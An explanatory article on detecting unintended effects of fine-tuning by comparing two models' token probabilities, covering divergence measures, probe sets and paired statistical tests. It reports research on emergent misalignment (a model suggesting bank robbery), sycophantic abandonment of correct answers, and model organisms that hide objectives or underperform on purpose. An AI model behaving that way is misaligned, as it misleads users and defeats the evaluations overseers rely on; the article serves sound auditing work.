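# Using changes in confidence to detect which behaviours a fine-tune altered

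## What changes when a model is fine-tuned, and what an auditor wants to know

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, teach a specialised skill or make a model safer. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because every behaviour depends on the same weights, a fine-tune can alter answers on subjects far from those in its training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. To find out what a fine-tune did, an auditor can compare the checkpoint saved before it, called the reference model, with the one saved after it, called the tuned model.

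The simplest way to compare the original and fine-tuned models is to ask both the same questions and read their answers. A language model also assigns a probability to any text, including answers it would almost never give. Some changes affect these probabilities even when the changed behaviour is too rare to appear in a sample of answers. Comparing the probabilities might therefore reveal which capabilities or dispositions changed, including ones nobody intended to change.

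### From a context to a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any context it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit ℓ(v) and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(ℓ(u))

If a vocabulary has two tokens with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both logits does not change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits in the same context.

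To write an answer, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of its token probabilities, a factorisation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the basis of modern language models:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

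If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is their product, 0.36. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003, even though nothing in it is surprising. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and often divide by the number of tokens so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length.

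Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to a token, an answer or a whole text. It is unrelated to tone, since a model can write "I am certain" in a sentence to which it gave a low probability. A model's confidence profile is its set of scores on a fixed collection of prompts or texts, called the probe set. A confidence shift is the difference between the two models' scores on one item.

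Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent of them are correct. A fine-tune can greatly increase a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, spoiling its calibration without making it more accurate.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model prompts with example answers and raises the probability of each token in those answers. It is the usual way to teach the question-and-answer format, and it makes features of the examples more frequent in the model's own text.

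Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A popular version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference model's. It uses the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the reference model's. Training pushes the better answer's log-ratio above the worse one's.

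Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or code with unit tests, and reinforces the attempts that pass. A training run may repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert says this turns behaviours that worked only occasionally in the starting model into robust ones.

These methods differ in how much room they leave for side effects. Preference training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, while many RLVR projects have removed that penalty to let the model explore. DPO's formula rewards only the gap in probability between the better and worse answers, so both probabilities can fall as long as the worse answer's falls further. This often happens in practice, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear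 nowhere in the training data. If they are right, DPO also changes behaviour that no one specified as a goal.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it tries or is well prompted. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model if the model's chance of solving it correctly is far enough above zero to rule out lucky guesses. A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Much of the literature calls this a "propensity", and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists biases, stylistic preferences, personality-like traits and value alignment as examples. Capabilities and dispositions need different scales. More capability is better on most tests, but a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item both a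 lower and an upper bound.

Suppose someone asks which enzyme aspirin inhibits. The reference model gives the correct answer, cyclooxygenase, a probability of 0.80 and a refusal 0.02. After a fine-tune meant to discourage medical advice, the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 and a refusal 0.90. But if the answer is made to start with "Aspirin inhibits the enzyme", both models give cyclooxygenase a probability of 0.80. The fine-tune left the capability intact and changed only the disposition to use it. An auditor who scored only the plain question would conclude that the fine-tune had erased the fact.

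Real training runs produce changes of this sort. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, then had a simulated user object in 11 different wordings. The SFT checkpoint abandoned its correct answer 12 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 32 per cent after DPO and stayed about the same through RLVR. Missing knowledge cannot explain the increase, because every model had initially answered the questions correctly.

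### Measuring the distance between two models

A confidence shift concerns a single token or answer. To compare everything two models predict at one position, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over tokens drawn from P. Suppose only "Yes" and "No" are possible at some position, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms and the tuned model as P, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. With the reference model as P, it is about 0.23, so a reported figure is ambiguous unless it specifies which model is P. KL divergence can also grow without limit when Q gives almost no probability to a token that is common under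 P.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M is (0.75, 0.25) and the two KL terms are 0.054 and 0.072, so the JS divergence, which is their average, is 0.063. JS divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

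Both measures can be small even when a change matters, because neither takes account of what tokens mean. If a token's probability rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, and its only rival falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference is only 0.014, less than a twentieth of the value in the "Yes" and "No" example. If the rare token begins a dangerous answer, this is the change an auditor would most want to know about.

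### Emergent misalignment

The best-known unintended effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues gave it that name in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with 6,000 coding requests and found that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it. When GPT-4o was trained on the car advice and then asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

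The effect can be large. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time before such a fine-tune and misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found harmlessness scores ranging from 73 on some questions to 99 on others, so an auditor who happened to choose the high-scoring questions could see almost nothing wrong. The training data doesn't have to look bad either. They also found broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones.

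Emergent misalignment also appears as a confidence shift. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They took pairs of fixed answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one aligned, and computed q, the average log-probability per token, for each answer. Their measure is how much the gap between the two grew:

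ΔS = [q(misaligned) − q(aligned)] for the tuned model − [q(misaligned) − q(aligned)] for the reference model

On ten validation pairs, the mean ΔS was between 0.29 and 0.30 for all three tuned models, and nine of the ten pairs moved towards the misaligned answer in each model. This means the misaligned answer's per-token probability rose by a factor of about 1.3 relative to the aligned answer's. When the models wrote freely on 168 other prompts, their misalignment rates were 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent. The finance model had the highest rate even though the confidence shifts were nearly identical. The different prompts may explain some of this gap, as may the fixed answers, which all came from the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir warn that ΔS does not directly estimate how often a model will produce misaligned text.

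### Three questions and the access they need

Ordinary evaluations are a poor way to find unexpected changes in behaviour. They test only the capabilities or dispositions their designers had in mind, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The same limit applies to the formal definition in *Position*, where Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure of behaviour that exceeds a set threshold. In their illustration, a medical model recommends urgent care in 80 per cent of emergencies, then 90 per cent after a fine-tune, then 20 per cent after a change of prompt. With a threshold of 50 points, only the last change counts as a shift. The definition works well here only if somebody has already thought to measure how often the model recommends urgent care.

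An auditor who has not yet thought of the right measure has three things to find out:

- Did the model change?
- Where did it change: on which prompts, at which tokens, inside which parts of the network?
- What does the change mean for behaviour?

Knowing that a fine-tune changed a model does not tell an auditor which behaviours it altered. For example, a KL divergence of 0.3 across a probe set shows that the model changed, but it could equally come from a chattier style or a new willingness to deceive.

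An auditor who can only sample answers, for example through a chat window, can detect large changes and describe common ones, but rare ones are harder. By the arithmetic in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a behaviour that never appears in 128 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, although amplifying the difference between the original and fine-tuned models can reveal rare misaligned answers. With token probabilities from both models, an auditor can score a rare answer directly instead of waiting for it to appear, and can see for which prompts and tokens the probabilities changed. Full vocabulary logits also allow methods such as *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the words a fine-tune boosted and needs only the two models' output logits and a shared tokenizer.

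An auditor with access to the weights gets all of this and can also see the model's internal activity, which is needed to locate a change inside the network. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that sometimes signalled misalignment before it appeared in sampled answers. With any level of access, an auditor still has to observe the model's behaviour to learn how a change affects it.

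Auditing is difficult even with generous access. Kocher and colleagues describe two exercises with model organisms, which are models that researchers fine-tune to have a known unusual behaviour. In one, teams looked for a hidden objective built around 52 biases, and some failed after tens of researcher-hours. In the other, auditors had to tell models that underperform on purpose from harmless decoys, and they classified one model in five correctly.

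Auditors often can't read the training data, because developers often withhold it even when they publish the weights. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025; 24 came with open weights, but 14 of those 24 came without open data. Having the data may not help much either. When Blank and colleagues searched the preference data behind OLMo's increase in sycophancy, they found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give in to a false objection in any of them. Most of the effect came from pairs in which a large model, itself prone to giving in, had written the preferred answer and a much smaller model had written the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when the labels were swapped.

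## Building two confidence profiles and subtracting them

An auditor who can get token probabilities from both models can compare the models without seeing any training data. The auditor chooses a probe set, fixes the exact text, scores it under both models, subtracts one set of scores from the other, and groups the results by topic or behaviour.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a fine-tune made a model refuse more often. The probe set might be 100 questions about medicines and 100 about cooking, each followed by the continuation "I can't help with that." Both models receive identical text, and the auditor subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the continuation from the tuned model's. If these confidence shifts average 3.0 for medicines and 0.2 for cooking, the refusal has typically become about 20 times as likely on medical questions and only slightly more likely on cooking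 questions. The average over all 200 questions is 1.6, which doesn't show the difference between the two topics.

Groups can come from the probe set or from clustering. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used both in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They compared written answers instead of probabilities, but the grouping works the same way. One of their prompt collections came with 135 categories of personality and values. Another had 23,679 prompts, and they converted each one into a vector that represents its meaning, then sorted neighbouring vectors into 50 groups. Prompts in a group resemble each other, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such similarity tripled the standard error on one reading test.

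The same procedure works on a much larger scale. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scored 1,018 models on the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each model's profile is a list of its 10,000 log-probabilities, each minus the model's own average. If a tuned model's log-probabilities were all 5 lower than the reference model's, the two centred profiles would be identical. Centring helps show where a change is concentrated, but an auditor should also keep the average, because a uniform fall is a change too.

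Both models must run at the same numerical precision. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and their starting points. Compressing the weights of 50 models to 8 bits produced a median of 0.44. The two sets of models differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, an auditor who compressed only one of the two models could measure mostly the effect of compression. Using more passages wouldn't fix this, because compression moved models of the same family in nearly the same direction.

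### Which scale to subtract on

Subtracting raw probabilities treats a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 the same as a rise from 0.500 to 0.501, although the first doubles how often something happens. The log-ratio fixes this for rare events but barely registers changes near certainty. Log-odds handle both ends:

log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Reference | Tuned | Raw difference | Log-ratio | Difference in log-odds |
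|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the chance of anything else happening has halved, which matters if 0.98 was the probability of refusing a dangerous request. When only two tokens are possible, the log-odds are the difference between their logits. A whole sentence usually has such a low probability that its log-odds and log-probability are almost equal.

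However, log-odds can make trivial changes look large. A rise from one in a billion to one in ten million is a shift of 4.6 that few auditors would care about. Reporting the two probabilities next to the shift helps. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* clips the lowest 2 per cent of log-probabilities to solve a related problem, in which a few extremely unlikely passages would dominate the distances.

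### What to score

The probability of a fixed continuation, as in the refusal example, is the most direct score. It covers only the wording the auditor chose.

For multiple-choice questions, the auditor can instead compare the probabilities of the option letters. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces this practice to models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions too poorly for researchers to interpret their written answers. But a chat model may open with "Sure" or a refusal, leaving little probability for any letter. If A has 0.02 and B has 0.01, rescaling them to add up to one gives A a 67 per cent share and hides the 97 per cent that went to other tokens. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, and raised particular doubts about sensitive questions, where refusals are likely. The same score therefore measures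 different things when the reference model is a raw text predictor and the tuned model is a chat assistant.

The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can also miss changes in behaviour. Pope and colleagues examined a Llama 3 model after a technique called knowledge editing had rewritten ten facts in its weights. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on personality questions hardly changed, but the edited model's free text drifted into politics in Belarus and Albania, and the model was more likely to justify harm or deception.

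Length-normalised probability is the average log-probability per token. Researchers often report it as perplexity, the exponential of minus that average, so predictable text has low perplexity. Averaging dilutes local changes, so a shift of 3 in one token's log-probability moves the average for a 100-token answer by only 0.03. Predictable text also isn't necessarily good or true. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a string of repetitions was among the texts with the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning that limits how much a model can retain about any one training example. The resulting models often wrote text with lower perplexity than an ordinarily fine-tuned model did,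 yet they got more facts wrong.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · ln p(v)

Entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely. If a fine-tune changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy stays at 0.325 nats, even though the answer has flipped.

To measure agreement across samples, the auditor draws several answers to one question and compares how alike they are. With a suitable comparison, answers that differ only in wording can count as the same. But a model can score highly by giving the same wrong answer every time, and a behaviour too rare to appear in the samples doesn't affect the score.

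Stated confidence is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. A model often has to be large and instruction-tuned to give a usable figure, so a reference model without that tuning may have no meaningful score to subtract. A fine-tune can also teach a model to write "90 per cent" more often without changing its answers.

These scores are not interchangeable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores based on token probabilities or agreement, using six models and three tasks. After SFT, the scores became worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. For most of the models, average token probability tended to rise on answers that had got worse. Agreement tended to fall on answers that had improved. An auditor who tries several scores and reports the most striking one could support almost any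 conclusion about the fine-tune.

### Whose text to score

Text written by the reference model shows what the fine-tune suppressed, and text written by the tuned model shows what it added. In the aspirin example, the log-ratio is −2.8 for the reference model's usual answer, "cyclooxygenase", and 3.8 for the tuned model's usual refusal. An auditor who scored only the reference model's answer would not see that a refusal had replaced it.

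The direction of the average shift depends on which model wrote the text. Averaged over the reference model's own samples, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference from the tuned model, and a KL divergence is never negative. Any fine-tune that changes the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's text and, for the same reason, raises that of the tuned model's text. In the earlier KL example, where the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the tuned model gives it 0.6, the average log-ratio is −0.23 on reference-written answers and 0.31 on tuned-written ones. Since an average loss of confidence in the old answers is expected, the useful information is which answers moved much more than the rest.

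*TuneShift-KD* (2026) uses a related comparison to find prompts on which a fine-tune added specialised knowledge. Both models answer each prompt, and the method scores both answers under the tuned model. It keeps a prompt if the tuned model's answer has a perplexity below 1.5 and the reference model's answer does not. An auditor can score both answers under both models to detect losses of confidence as well as gains.

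Third-party text, such as encyclopedia articles or forum posts, is the same for every comparison and doesn't need to be generated, but it may show neither kind of change. A passage about bridge construction contains no refusals, so its probability could stay the same after a fine-tune that doubled the refusal rate. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* also gives a formula that turns differences between profiles into a KL divergence, but the formula assumes that both models closely approximate the source of the passages, which is doubtful for a chat assistant scored on raw web text. Unrelated text is more useful when the auditor compares the logits of the whole vocabulary at each position, as Kocher and colleagues do, instead of only the token that comes next.

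Text the auditor writes also counts as third-party text. Unlike sampled text, it can include a behaviour that neither model would produce in a thousand attempts.

### Why a computed probability can beat sampling

Suppose a fine-tune doubles the rate of some harmful answer from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. To detect this by sampling, an auditor needs enough answers from each model to tell the two rates apart. The usual formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂ gives the number per model:

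n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference of this size at 80 per cent. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500. The auditor would expect about 24 harmful answers from the reference model and 47 from the tuned one. Someone would have to classify all 47,000 answers to find them. If both rates were a tenth as high, the auditor would need about 235,000 answers per model. Common behaviours need large samples too. *evalci* (2026) warns that a 2-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

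Computing the probability of a fixed string requires no sampling. The auditor feeds in the prompt and the string together, and one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in the string. The string's probability for that prompt is exact, up to rounding, whether it is 0.1 or one in a billion.

The choice of prompts still adds uncertainty. In Miller's example of a multiple-choice test, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Scoring each question by that probability instead of by one sampled answer removes two-thirds of the variance in the average score, and the rest comes from which questions were on the test. Asking both models the same questions and subtracting their scores question by question reduces the variance of the difference further, halving it if the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation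 of 0.5.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which concentrates output on the most likely tokens, is not a substitute. At temperature zero the model always outputs the most likely token, so a behaviour that occurs 0.2 per cent of the time disappears from the samples.

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses fixed-string scoring to detect a change too weak for ordinary sampling to pick up. It examines whether an outside auditor could tell that a company had used customers' private documents in reinforcement learning. The auditor plants documents containing a rare marker. When the marker is present, the auditor gives good feedback to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a string of random capital letters. If the company trains on those documents, the model should become slightly more likely to write the pattern when it sees the marker.

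To test this, the auditor takes an answer to a new question, cuts it at the point where the pattern would appear, and computes the pattern's log-probability there. The score is

Δ = ln P(pattern | document with marker, question, start of answer) − ln P(pattern | same document without marker, question, start of answer)

averaged over many documents kept out of training. This subtracts two contexts under one model, which suits an outsider with no access to the reference model. An auditor who had both models could compute Δ for each and subtract again, removing any effect the marker had before training.

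The average Δ was about 0.08 on a question-answering task, so the marker made the pattern roughly 8 per cent more likely. If a model wrote the pattern in 0.1 per cent of answers without the marker, detecting a rise of that size by sampling would take about 2.4 million answers in each condition. With string scoring, Chen and colleagues detected 67 per cent of the models trained on the documents, with a wide interval of 33 to 77 per cent, while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the others. Planted examples made up 1 per cent of the training data in this test, and the signal almost vanished when their share was 0.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues set the detection threshold using 50 models that they knew had not trained on the documents, and an auditor of a real service would not have such a group.

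### One behaviour, many wordings

The main weakness of string scoring is that an auditor looking for deception or bad medical advice has to guess the wording and may guess wrong. The canary study avoids this because the auditor invented the string.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" can be the same answer, but they compete for probability, so a correct answer can score badly if the model gives a synonym more probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost this way as the total probability of all the synonyms minus that of the one string being scored, summed over the options.

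In a comparison of two models, this can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the reference model writes "I can't help with that" with probability 0.10 and other refusals with a total probability of 0.05. After fine-tuning, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.40. The scored string is now less than half as likely, but the total probability of refusal has nearly tripled, from 0.15 to 0.44.

Scoring several wordings and adding their probabilities helps, provided none of the wordings is the beginning of another. But no list will be complete. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the number of possible continuations is enormous even for a small model.

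*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring how readily a model gives instructions for making dangerous substances. The measures were the probability of one complete sentence of instructions, the probability of its most informative word given the words before it, and how often that word appeared in sampled answers. The sentence probability takes a single pass to compute but may not reflect the real chance of a useful answer. The keyword probability takes no more compute and is higher, but it is relevant only if an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling comes closest to the quantity of interest but takes the most compute. An audit could sensibly use the sentence or keyword probabilities to find suspicious prompts, then sample answers to those prompts.

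### Practical traps

Chat models are trained with a template, a set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A raw reference model may not have been trained on those markers. The auditor can give both models the same characters, or give each the format it handles best, and the two choices can produce different shifts. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models had lower perplexity than the public model on the template used in training and higher perplexity on another. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that the measured gain from a fine-tune depended on the prompt given to the untuned model.

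Average log-probabilities per token are not directly comparable when the two models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. If both models give a 12-byte string a total log-probability of −6, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into four, their averages per token are −2 and −1.5. Dividing by bytes instead gives −0.5 for both. Most fine-tunes keep the original tokeniser, but some add special tokens, so it helps to check that the probe text splits the same way under both.

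Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the top few tokens at each position. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.004, and the token is missing from the tuned model's top 20, where the lowest probability is 0.001. The auditor knows only that the probability fell at least fourfold. Entering zero for the missing value would make the log-ratio infinite, and leaving the item out would discard some of the largest shifts. Entropy and KL divergence also can't be calculated exactly without probabilities for the full vocabulary. Fixed-string scoring needs an interface that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies, because the tokens in a string of random capitals will rarely be among a model's top 20.

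A probe set that omits the affected area is harder to notice, because nothing in the results looks wrong. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Their method confirmed no differences on the 135 categories of personality and values. It did confirm differences in about 10 of 50 groups of prompts that asked the models to continue sentences about people and other named subjects. In those groups, the tuned model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and got more facts wrong. An auditor with only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the fine-tune had no side effects.

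## Testing whether the model changed at all

Confidence shifts are rarely exactly zero. Even two copies of the same model can give slightly different scores to the same text, because rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. An auditor needs to distinguish a real change from this noise and from chance effects of which prompts were chosen for the probe set. The standard tests were built for the older problem of detecting changes in the data given to a fixed model.

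### Old data against new data

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays from one scanner and later buys a different scanner. The unchanged classifier could become less accurate without any error message. A two-sample test compares a batch of old images with a batch of new ones, under the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of the cases in which nothing changed.

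Images are hard to compare this way because each contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and many two-sample tests lose power as the number of values grows. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing the images before testing them. They worked mainly with MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. They added noise to the test images, rotated and shifted them, made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, or removed images of one class. The change affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the relevant images, depending on the experiment.

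Some of the methods used raw pixels or condensed them with general-purpose techniques. Another passed the images through a classifier already trained to recognise the ten classes and compared its output probabilities. The methods applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new values, to each pixel or probability. They used a stricter threshold to allow for running many tests at once.

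They also trained a domain classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two batches differ. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of three methods detected.

| New images | Raw pixels | Trained classifier's probabilities | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

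The trained classifier's probabilities did best overall. Lipton and colleagues had earlier given a reason to expect this when only the mix of classes changes. If the classifier separates the classes well enough, any such change also alters the distribution of its outputs. That argument doesn't cover noise or rotation, but the method worked well on those too. Testing ten numbers instead of MNIST's 784 pixels probably helped, but it isn't the whole explanation, because techniques that condensed the images to 32 numbers did worse.

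Partial shifts were harder to detect. With 10,000 new images, the best method detected 86 per cent of shifts that affected every image but 66 per cent of those that affected one image in ten. An auditor has the same difficulty with a fine-tune that changes the answers to only a few prompts.

The domain classifier needed more data, but it can also show what changed. Rabanser and colleagues ranked images by how confidently it labelled them as new, then looked at the top of the list. When they tried this on MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as interchangeable, many of the top images were sixes. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The difference was statistically clear, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet it did not harm the digit classifier's accuracy. (The domain classifier's odds also estimate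 how much likelier an example is in the new data than in the old, which is an importance weight.)

### Same prompts, two models

To test whether the model changed, the auditor runs both models on the same prompts and finds the difference between their scores on each one. Old and new X-rays can't be paired this way because they show different patients.

Suppose the auditor measures the log-probability of a refusal on six prompts:

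| Prompt | Reference | Tuned | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.0 | −8.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −7.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −6.0 | −5.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −4.5 | −4.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −3.0 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.2 |

The average rises by 0.3. An unpaired t-test compares this with the spread of scores within each column, which is about 2.8, and gives a p-value of about 0.86. The test misses the shift because scores vary far more between prompts than between the two models.

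A paired test uses only the last column. If the fine-tune had no systematic effect, each shift would be as likely to be negative as positive. All six shifts would then have the same sign in 2 of 64 cases, so the p-value is 0.03. The null hypothesis is that refusals did not become systematically more or less likely on prompts like these. The models can differ and still satisfy this hypothesis. An auditor with both sets of weights could check whether they are identical by comparing the files.

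For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual paired test is McNemar's, from 1947. It ignores every question on which the models agree and tests whether the disagreements favour one of them. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies a version of it to compressed language models. In a typical comparison, with accuracy near 50 per cent and disagreement on 10 per cent of questions, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the error bars about 2.2 times too wide, which would take five times as many questions to offset.

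Their results also show that a test of average accuracy can miss changes that cancel out. They ran two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. One changed 9.0 per cent of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. The other changed 8.7 per cent of answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out and its accuracy didn't fall. McNemar's test correctly gave no sign that the second model was worse. An auditor who wants to know whether behaviour changed at all would still care about those changed answers, because a fine-tune could make a model refuse more on one topic and less on another without moving the average. Averaging the absolute size of the shifts avoids this cancellation, but the auditor then has to compare the result with the noise between two runs of the reference model.

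Some questions are more useful than others for detecting small changes. On one test of 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and found 5,604 questions on which its result never varied. The remaining questions included 86 per cent of the answers that changed in a 4-bit version of the model. Repeated checks need less computation if they skip the stable questions, but skipping them would be risky when looking for unintended effects of a fine-tune, which could greatly change an answer that had been stable.

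The auditor can also train a domain classifier to distinguish the reference model's answers from the tuned model's, then read the answers it classifies most confidently. Any consistent difference is enough to separate the two sets, so the classifier may detect only that the tuned model uses more bullet points.

### Betting on a difference

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a test that an auditor can run one prompt at a time to detect a change in a particular behaviour. Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1. A toxicity score, for example, might estimate the share of readers who would find the answer toxic.

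The test works like a series of bets that the models differ. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network φ converts the reference model's score b and the tuned model's score b′ into numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The auditor then multiplies the current wealth by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The network learns from earlier prompts to give high values to scores typical of the reference model and low values to scores typical of the tuned model. It bets on each prompt before training on it. The tolerance ε sets how large a difference the auditor will ignore.

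Suppose ε is zero and each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.2 if the network guesses correctly and by 0.8 if it guesses wrongly. If the network is right 60 per cent of the time, the wealth grows by about 2 per cent per prompt and typically reaches 20 after about 150 prompts. If the models behave alike, the network can do no better than chance, and the wealth tends to shrink.

The auditor declares a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. When the models don't differ, the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20. The guarantee also holds when the auditor allows a tolerance of ε, because if the true difference is at most ε, the expected value of S is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1.

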